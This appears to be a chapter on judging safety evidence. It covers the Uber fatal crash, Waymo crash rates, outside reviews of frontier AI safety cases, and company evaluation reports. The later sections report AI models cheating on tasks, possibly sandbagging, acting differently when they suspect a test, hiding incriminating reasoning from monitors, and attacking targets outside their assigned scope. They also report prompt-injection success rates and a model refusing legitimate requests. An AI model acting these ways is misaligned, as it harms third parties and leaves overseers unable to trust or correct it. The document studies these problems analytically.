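In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What the car did |
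|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Began a one-second wait |
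| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors registered her when the car was about 107 metres away. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, less than a third of the software's limit, would have stopped the car in that distance. But every time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. In this encounter, the car would have passed a test of whether its sensors registered an object but failed a test of whether its software recognised a pedestrian.

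Uber built in the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the wait, the software checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not use full braking to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

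The remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also described such distraction as a typical effect of automation. Uber's design relied on an attentive person, as Pai's lenient target for the aircraft alert does, but Uber had done too little to keep the driver attentive.

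The rest of the system did not act correctly and in time, and the hazard analysis had left out a common way for harm to occur. Earlier driving had not exposed either problem, although Uber's cars had covered this route about 50,000 times. Even that many trips provide little evidence about a situation that seldom arises on them. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the company's test cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the test car.

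### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes far more evidence about outcomes than Uber had. Its figures cover the whole system, including the remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

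| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction would be at least about 85%. The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance there, with about a 15% chance of having none.

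These reductions depend on the human crash rate used for comparison. Police records omit many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the rate of serious crashes, which probably favours the human drivers. Location matters more, because people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Measured against the Phoenix rate, Waymo's San Francisco cars would show a reduction of 66% instead of 90%. Waymo rightly weights the human rates by where its cars drive, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

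Koopman's objection that a company can choose a flattering comparison still applies. The human comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers and people driving old cars, so beating the average is a lower standard than beating a sober driver in a new car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. No comparable mileage data exist for sober, attentive drivers.

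Waymo's announcements sometimes claim more than its data support. One from earlier in 2026 compares its cars with human drivers "in the same driving conditions". Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo says in its description of its method that it cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. These limitations are unlikely to explain a reduction of 80% or more, but the result applies only to city streets in mild climates.

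The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these places. It doesn't show that any single component works well, since a weak detector may do no harm in a car that slows down when uncertainty is high. Waymo treats this comparison as separate from the question of whether its cars are safe enough, which it answers with a safety case before releasing new software. The road record then serves as a check on that safety case.

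### What records of use cannot settle

A system can change the data that people later use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both missed a case and nobody treated it, it did not count as a miss. If a false alert led a doctor to order both, the patient could be recorded as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals installed the new version, which suggests that false alerts added few cases to the records. But stable rates are not evidence of how many cases went unrecognised, because those cases would be missing from the records both before and after.

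Crash records can also miss crashes that a car causes without being touched. Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car while it was in traffic. If one of its cars stopped suddenly and two other vehicles collided while avoiding it, that crash would not count. The human figures leave out such crashes too, so the comparison is fair only if driverless cars cause them no more often than people do, and these data cannot show whether that is true.

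Selection effects are harder to rule out without random assignment. Waymo decides where to offer rides, and hospitals that have the staff to evaluate a sepsis model may also be better at tuning it and responding to its alerts. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had tuned the model before using it, so the results do not show how it performs in hospitals that don't tune it.

Systems change while evidence about their outcomes is still being collected. Waymo reports one crash rate for all its software releases because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each. If a new release were twice as dangerous as the last, the combined rate would barely change at first. Epic's model is designed to differ between hospitals, so even a test in four health systems covers only some of the versions in use.

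The rarer a harm is, the more miles it takes to measure its rate. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because its cars have not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. It instead cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover only crashes that human drivers have had, so they cannot show how often driverless cars might cause deaths in ways that human drivers do not.

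## Outside reviews of safety cases for frontier AI models

Waymo can check its safety case against millions of miles of driving, but developers of frontier AI models have no such record for the harms that worry them most, such as a model sabotaging the company that runs it. They instead use tests of the model to argue that it is safe, and some now present this argument as a safety case. Outside reviewers have examined a few of these cases claim by claim.

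### Why tests came to carry the argument

Two papers from 2024 introduced safety cases to frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues proposed using them to decide whether to deploy a model and focused on catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, considered a broader range of harms. As Feakins and colleagues recount, both groups justified the idea by pointing to industries that already use safety cases. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research agenda on safety cases the same year, and its researchers have since published templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also adopted the idea.

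Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, credit Buhl and colleagues with describing the inability argument, which older industries rarely needed. The developer argues that the model cannot cause a certain harm, so nobody has to establish what it would do if it could. Tests are the obvious evidence for this. Engineers design an aircraft's abilities in advance, but, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover a model's abilities after training it, so they have no full specification to check it against.

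### A safety case built on low scores

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) set out the argument and then tried to refute it.

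DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, and its ability to use that knowledge. Based on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness, DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither ability to the degree required.

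The earlier examples used high scores to support a safety claim and these safety cases use low ones, but the inference has the same form. A capability test works like a detector for a dangerous ability. Anyone who relies on a low score is assuming that the test rarely misses that ability, that the model has no more of it in use than in the test, and that the harm requires it.

The argument would hold if the model lacked just one of the two abilities, but both findings come from the same kind of test, so a single cause could make both wrong. For example, the model could deliberately do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind listed sandbagging among its doubts but did not rule it out.

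### Three questions about the tests

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They asked whether the tests were a fair proxy for the ability, whether the poor results were robust, and whether the results would carry over to a deployed model. They weighed the evidence for each claim using the Assurance 2.0 method.

| Claim | Support for it: stealth | Support for it: situational awareness |
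|---|---|---|
| The tests are a fair proxy for the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that would matter in use | Weak | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence that the model lacked real stealth ability, because a model with that ability should have done much better on them. A third was a long strategic task that a model could also fail through bad planning. The other two were weak evidence about stealth, since they partly measured other things, such as persuasion. The comparison with people was also weak, because DeepMind had few human results, and on two of the five tasks those results did not show the model doing worse than people.

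The 11 tests of situational awareness amounted to about three, because nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model could fail these nine by giving up too early or using its tools badly, even if it understood its situation.

Barrett and colleagues do not quantify this evidence because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the tests overlap. The overlap is the same problem as with Pai's 12 images of one sign, and invented numbers show how much it matters. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails any given test with probability 0.95, and a model that has it still fails with probability 0.4. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Eleven independent failures would have a combined ratio of about 13,600, and an assessor who began at even odds would be almost certain that the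 ability was absent. If the tests overlapped so much that the eleven failures counted as only three independent ones, the ratio would be about 13 and the same assessor would be 93% confident.

Even 93% confidence would apply only to the model as tested. DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself and in single sessions. Inside a company, the same model may have a memory, tools, access to documents, and instructions that describe its surroundings, so it may not need to work out its situation. The reviewers drew up their own description of such a system, with 11 components, and found that DeepMind's tests covered one.

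### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers countered with two disasters in which one bad change got past ordinary checks without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

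CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included any loss above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both events were also accidents, while DeepMind's reasoning was about scheming. But DeepMind's top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", does not mention scheming. If an accidental change can do this much damage without any concealment, a deliberate one might too.

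The scope of the claim was also unclear. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months. During that time, DeepMind's developers would be trying to improve some of the abilities in question, because a model that understands its situation is more useful.

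Later tests give some reason to take the expiry date seriously. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5, and misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios. These tests measured what the models tend to do rather than what they can do, so they don't refute the 2025 case. They do make good results harder to trust, because the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and usually behaved more safely when they did.

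### Research paper or grounds for deployment

How much these findings matter depends on what Google DeepMind used the safety case for. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, but could not establish whether it had supported one. The company cited the case in its Gemini 2.5 Pro report. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, however, the company described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those thresholds. The April 2026 version lists stealth and situational awareness as a capability level the company tracks.

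The reviewers thought well of the case as a piece of research. They praised its clear top claim, which avoids the harder problem of proving that a model has the right aims. They found the tests thoughtful, commended DeepMind for publishing them, and noted that the company was unusually open about several of the defeaters. They regarded the gaps as typical of the field.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified the top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the published review does not include a response from it. Closer contact might have settled some questions of scope quickly. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, and they used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop. Some of their objections are based on that method's guidance, such as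 its advice against arguments in which either of two claims would be enough to support the conclusion.

### A robot maker tries to reuse the case

A few months later, Barrett, Bloomfield and four others examined whether a customer could use DeepMind's safety case. Their August 2026 paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, described a 12-week exercise about a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The company requires losses below $10 million and a very low risk of injury.

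RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's case, for three reasons. DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google under Google's oversight, which customers do not get when they buy the model. The case ruled out only losses above $1 billion, which is 100 times RobotCorp's limit. It also had unresolved defeaters, some of which DeepMind had identified itself. DeepMind presented the case as an argument about the model's inability, but the team concluded that it was an argument about control because it depended on people watching the model.

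So the team started writing its own safety case. It restricted the agent to the product development team, added monitoring of the agent's code, and planned changes to the robots that would limit the damage if harmful code reached them. It also decided that a new version of the model could not add code until RobotCorp had repeated its checks. Even then the team could not justify using the agent, so it changed the decision from whether to deploy it to whether to invest in better controls and evidence.

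The exercise mainly tested a method for showing that decision-makers understand the systems they approve, and nobody built or tested the controls. RobotCorp's target, a probability of 1 in 10,000, had no derivation, much like the 93% in the SMIRK safety case. The exercise therefore can't show how safe such a coding agent would be. But the mismatch between Google's claim and RobotCorp's needs doesn't depend on the missing evidence, and real customers would face it too.

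### What a component safety case would contain

The RobotCorp team recommends that AI developers supply each model with a component safety case, which a customer can build into a safety case for its own product. Makers of parts for cars, railways and industrial control systems already work to standards that call for something similar. The document would have three main parts:

- **Conditions of use.** The developer states the assumptions under which its claims hold and what the customer has to do to keep them true, such as checking the model's code before using it.
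- **Failure data.** The developer describes how the model can fail and how often, so that the customer can judge how much its own safeguards have to catch.
- **Capability tests.** The developer publishes results that help the customer decide how capable a misbehaving model its safeguards should be able to stop, and ties them to one identified version of the model.

A customer could use the failure data to work out how reliable its own checks must be. Suppose the developer states that the agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 code changes, and RobotCorp expects 2,000 changes in three months, so about two will be dangerous. If the chance that one reaches a robot has to stay below 1 in 10,000 over the same period, RobotCorp's checks can miss at most 1 dangerous change in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, RobotCorp would have to catch all of 60,000 independent test faults to demonstrate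 that. It could not work this out without the developer's figure. Knowing it, RobotCorp would probably decide to limit the damage a bad change can do instead of relying on checks alone.

The failure data would have to be as sound as any other score. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 measured on ordinary web software might not hold for robots, so the customer would first have to compare its own work with the developer's tests. It also matters that the data are tied to one version of the model. Lee and colleagues warn that a supplier may update a model outside its customer's control, which undermines any safety case that assumed a fixed configuration.

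The simplest component safety case would be a true inability argument, which holds whatever the customer does. The RobotCorp team expects such arguments to stop working for the most capable models. A safety case could instead show that the model has the right aims and is therefore safe everywhere, but the team knows of no safety case that does this. That leaves customers to design their own controls and prove that they work, which the team found difficult even on paper.

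### Safety cases written after the model is finished

A component safety case would improve what developers hand over, but they could still write it after building the model. Feakins and colleagues object to this order. In older industries such as aviation, engineers make an engine safe through decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it confirm only part of the safety argument. Frontier AI developers instead tend to finish a model, look for dangerous behaviour and argue that the model is safe because they found none.

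The timing of a safety case affects what it can change. A team that lists its hazards before training can remove some material about weapons from the training data. If it first considers the hazard when the model is ready for release, its main options are to add filters or delay the release. Feakins and colleagues also criticise proposals to write separate safety cases for separate stages, such as early training, because a decision at one stage can create a hazard at another.

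Some of the reviewers' criticisms concern the arguments themselves. In one published template for cyberattacks, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel attack rests on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The reviewers also question a definition of harm that starts at billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard only once the expected damage passes that threshold. Engineers would normally record the hazard first and then estimate how severe it could be.

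Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues recommended safety cases partly because safety-critical industries use them. Feakins and colleagues' central objection is that if AI developers take the name but leave out the hazard analysis, the record of those industries gives no reason to trust the result. That is right, but the record is weaker than the argument assumes because, as Leveson points out, there is little evidence on whether safety cases work. Feakins and colleagues also concede that many of the older industries' quantitative methods may not suit frontier models. Their own example, which covers deceptive models and weapons, is a sketch based on published research, not a case for a real model.

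### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

A reviewer with access to the developer can examine more than the published argument. In early 2026, Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic calls it a risk report, but its structure is much like that of a safety case. In it, Anthropic identifies eight ways sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, argues that each adds little risk, and supports this with four general claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates them one by one.

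| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the current safeguards | Significant issues | Agrees |

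The second claim describes a test result, which is reassuring only if the third claim holds. METR accepted the result but was unsure of the inference, a pattern similar to that in the DeepMind review. Its main worry was that Opus 4.6 might recognise an artificial scenario as a test and behave differently. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one of METR's own sets of long software tasks. This cheating is much less serious than sabotage, but it suggests that the assessment could have missed other misbehaviour.

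METR agreed fully with Anthropic about five of the eight routes to catastrophe and mostly agreed about the other three. The arguments about those three routes all relied on the same assessment, so a single flaw in it would weaken all of them.

METR also objected to the evidence about the model's capabilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees said that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of them had first answered differently, including two who thought it was already possible, and Anthropic had followed up with those five. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them to change their minds.

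Overall, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks of use provide almost no evidence about the rate of a rare catastrophe, but they provide better evidence about the model's abilities, because many users would have noticed if it could do far more than its developer believed.

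Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions, which resolved several of METR's objections. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated how well the model could carry out a suspicious task unnoticed. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability, but made METR expect more undetected errors elsewhere. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, though METR (2026) still recommends that readers use its review of the original version. In return for access, Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and its only redaction led METR to reword one minor point, but METR wants to end such vetoes.

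### A conclusion the evidence did not establish

METR's next review distinguished even more sharply between whether a claim was true and how well the argument supported it. In another report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show a limit to its abilities. The company relied mainly on the same survey of 16 people.

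METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% would have given the same answer. One of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR added that ruling out full automation was not enough, because partial automation could speed up AI research dangerously.

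METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. This matters most before a release, when a company has no record of public use to rely on. If the argument needs evidence from after the release, it could not have justified releasing the model.

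Outside review is not yet routine even at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request a review of the company's risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and urges it to do so next time.

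## Safety claims in AI companies' reports and announcements

METR could question Anthropic's staff, but most readers have only what a company publishes when it releases a model. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, posted on his website AI Lab Watch in June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman compared the published test results of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with the conclusions the companies drew from them. The tests measured dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Stein-Perlman argued that the companies usually did not explain why their results, which were often high, meant that the models were safe. They also rarely said what results would have changed their minds.

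### A biology result and a software result

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous abilities in this area because it did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The only scores the company published came from six multiple-choice tests, and Stein-Perlman objected that it gave no human scores for comparison. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) also found that DeepMind had compared the model only with other Gemini models. When they added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three tests and roughly level on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so the comparison on that test favors the model.

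These scores do not show that the model was dangerous, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. But the model matched experts on every published test, so those tests did not show that it lacked any relevant ability. DeepMind's conclusion must have rested mainly on its open-ended testing, which it mentioned without publishing the results.

In the software example, Anthropic had concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic scored the model at 0.24 and its predecessor at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the predecessor on the same tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for the predecessor was therefore ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Stein-Perlman blames poor elicitation. Elicitation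 means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it better tools or more attempts.

Anthropic's report warned that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores", but did not properly explain the difference. Some of the difference may come from how the two organisations calculated their scores. Without a proper explanation, readers can't tell whether the score of 0.24 reflects the model's limits or the test's, and it supports Anthropic's conclusion only if it reflects the model's.

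How a company counts attempts can matter just as much. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Meta's model scored 5% on one set of hacking tests, and other researchers raised that to 100% with better elicitation. Stein-Perlman accepts Meta's conclusion that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's evidence could not support it. Stein-Perlman picked these examples because they were bad, so they do not show how common such errors are.

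### When safety began to depend on filters

Later in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might substantially help someone make a biological weapon. A company that says this can no longer argue that its model is unable to do harm. It has to stop dangerous users from getting help through its products, and the companies relied mainly on classifiers for that. It also has to stop anyone from stealing the model, because a thief could run it without the classifiers.

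The same classifier score then had to support much more. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with a weapon, and a classifier misses 1% of the requests. If the model can't give useful help, the ten missed requests do no harm, and neither would 500. If it can, up to ten people a year get past the main safeguard, and the company also needs to know whether the classifier runs on every product, whether those people can share the wording that worked, and how well the model is protected against theft.

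Some companies offered much less evidence than others. xAI reported that its model, even without filters, answered none of the harmful requests in its test, and 1% when testers used a jailbreak. These figures measure how often the model refused prompts that xAI chose. Such refusals would not stop someone who stole the model and retrained it to comply.

### Figures and claims from 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company made its case in three documents: *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026), both published with it. The table shows their figures next to their claims, along with results that VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol is the OpenAI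 model that Astra replaced.

| Figure | Test conditions | Claim in the body of the report | Claim in the announcement or press | Links the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks (Sol: 59%) | Prompts designed to get around refusals | Astra "more robustly refuses" such requests | Its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | Whether other safeguards stop the requests it does not refuse |
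| Astra resisted 99.79% of injected instructions | OpenAI's own automated attacker | "Our most robust model to prompt injection to date" | "Significantly more robust" than Sol, with no figure | How often attackers try, and what a success costs |
| Astra never attacked a planted target (Sol: 55%) | Very hard hacking tasks, without production safeguards | Zero "does not establish" that it respects every boundary | It "made no such attempts in these tests" | Behaviour in other tasks, as OpenAI states |
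| Injected instructions never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding, but 57.1% did on a graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts, with safeguards on the interface | Separate rates for each setting, number of attempts and set of safeguards | VentureBeat gave both results | How many attempts real attackers make, and what a success costs |

The claim in the third row is the most carefully qualified. OpenAI built this test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Researchers took the hardest exercises and planted a tempting target outside the assigned one. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the result is only limited evidence about other tasks, and expanded its discussion of such limits six days after the release.

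A test by the UK's AI Security Institute showed why the caution was needed. The institute simulated hard hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the institute found that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra had done far better than Sol in OpenAI's test of similar behaviour, so the two tests gave opposite results. Astra often suspected that the institute's scenario was a simulation, and nobody yet knows how much that affected its actions.

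### How much more robust?

The claim that Astra resists injected instructions better than Sol is well supported, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. In OpenAI's test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold reduction. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attackers, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions and gave the attacker 15 attempts per scenario. In that test, the success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold reduction. OpenAI had trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in its test, which may partly explain why the reduction was larger in that test than in Gray Swan's.

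The number of attempts explains some of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.0021)¹⁵ ≈ 0.031

The rest presumably comes from stronger attacks or harder settings. A customer who lets Astra read email from strangers while it has access to a bank account needs to know the rate for that setting, and can't learn it from the claim that Astra is "significantly more robust" than Sol.

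The results for Opus 4.6 show the effect of repeated attempts more clearly. On a graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success would have been almost certain well before the 200th, so attacks must fail repeatedly in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. Safeguards lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%. Anthropic published these results along with the 0% from the coding test, which it could truthfully have advertised alone.

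The rise in refusals from 59% to 91.5% may also overstate the improvement. OpenAI does not describe the prompts behind those figures, but for similar tests in the system card it used prompts from attacker models told to get past earlier GPT models, and it says it therefore expected the earlier models to do worse. It also included prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, which makes Astra's own score more convincing. OpenAI warns that these tests measure "one layer of robustness in our safety stack". The claim that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk depends on several layers, including classifiers, monitoring and stricter settings for suspicious accounts, and a refusal rate does not measure how often a request gets past all of them.

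### Fewer alarms from a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model, using a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions to count actions that a user would strongly object to. The monitor flagged 34 such actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, which the *Safety overview* describes as "roughly half as many flags".

The comparison assumes that the monitor is equally good at catching both models. OpenAI reports in the same documents that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious actions but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have taken such actions equally often. Worse detection is unlikely to explain the whole reduction in flags, because OpenAI found that highly destructive actions can usually be recognized without the reasoning. It could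 still explain part of the reduction, as in the training run Google described, where a model openly discussed fewer shortcuts but left a larger share of the ones it took unmentioned. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, although the reduction in flags was about the same when OpenAI excluded those tasks.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI described Astra as its most intelligent and aligned system to date. That claim compares Astra only with OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI also disclosed a decline in monitorability, listing it among the seven main points of its overview. The system card's summary of the alignment results now refers readers to the limitations caused by Astra's awareness of being tested, but the matching paragraph of the overview does not.

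Other reports give drawbacks along with improvements. Anthropic summarises Claude Sonnet 5's results on hacking-related coding requests as "more mixed", because the model refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public tests for a classifier released in 2025. It adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better, which gives a buyer with a high-risk use a reason to consider one of those instead.

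### What company reports leave out

Two studies have checked more systematically what such reports contain. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, all from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared these with STREAM, a standard that lists what outsiders need to know about a test of chemical or biological knowledge. At least one company gave some of the required information for 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single test was documented that fully. The best-documented tests of o3 and Opus 4 each met 11 criteria at least partly, and the best for Gemini met 5 of the 19 that applied.

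No company gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said which results would have overturned its conclusion. The last omission matters most for a safety claim, because a score is not evidence that a model is safe if no score would have led the company to call the model dangerous.

A test's format can also change what its scores mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggests no increase in risk. In OpenAI's version, the models had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may have hidden progress in a dangerous skill.

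Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, covered more reports in less detail. They scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers on nine kinds of information, from 0 for none to 2 for a thorough account. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers had evaluated (1.25). They scored lowest on the testers' resources and access to the model (0.35), and on how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15).

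How much a low rate of misbehaviour shows about safety depends partly on the tester's access to the model. OpenAI's card for Astra states that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had three days with the model and could read its reasoning for two of them. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour, but Astra showed awareness of being tested in at least 41% of samples at the two settings reported. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. Without those details, readers would probably have found the result reassuring.

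Both studies graded disclosure, not the quality of the testing. *Audit Cards* would give a company full marks for the item on review processes if it reported having none and justified this. Both studies also depended on the researchers' judgement, and Reed and colleagues accept that others could score some items differently.

### Results with and without safeguards

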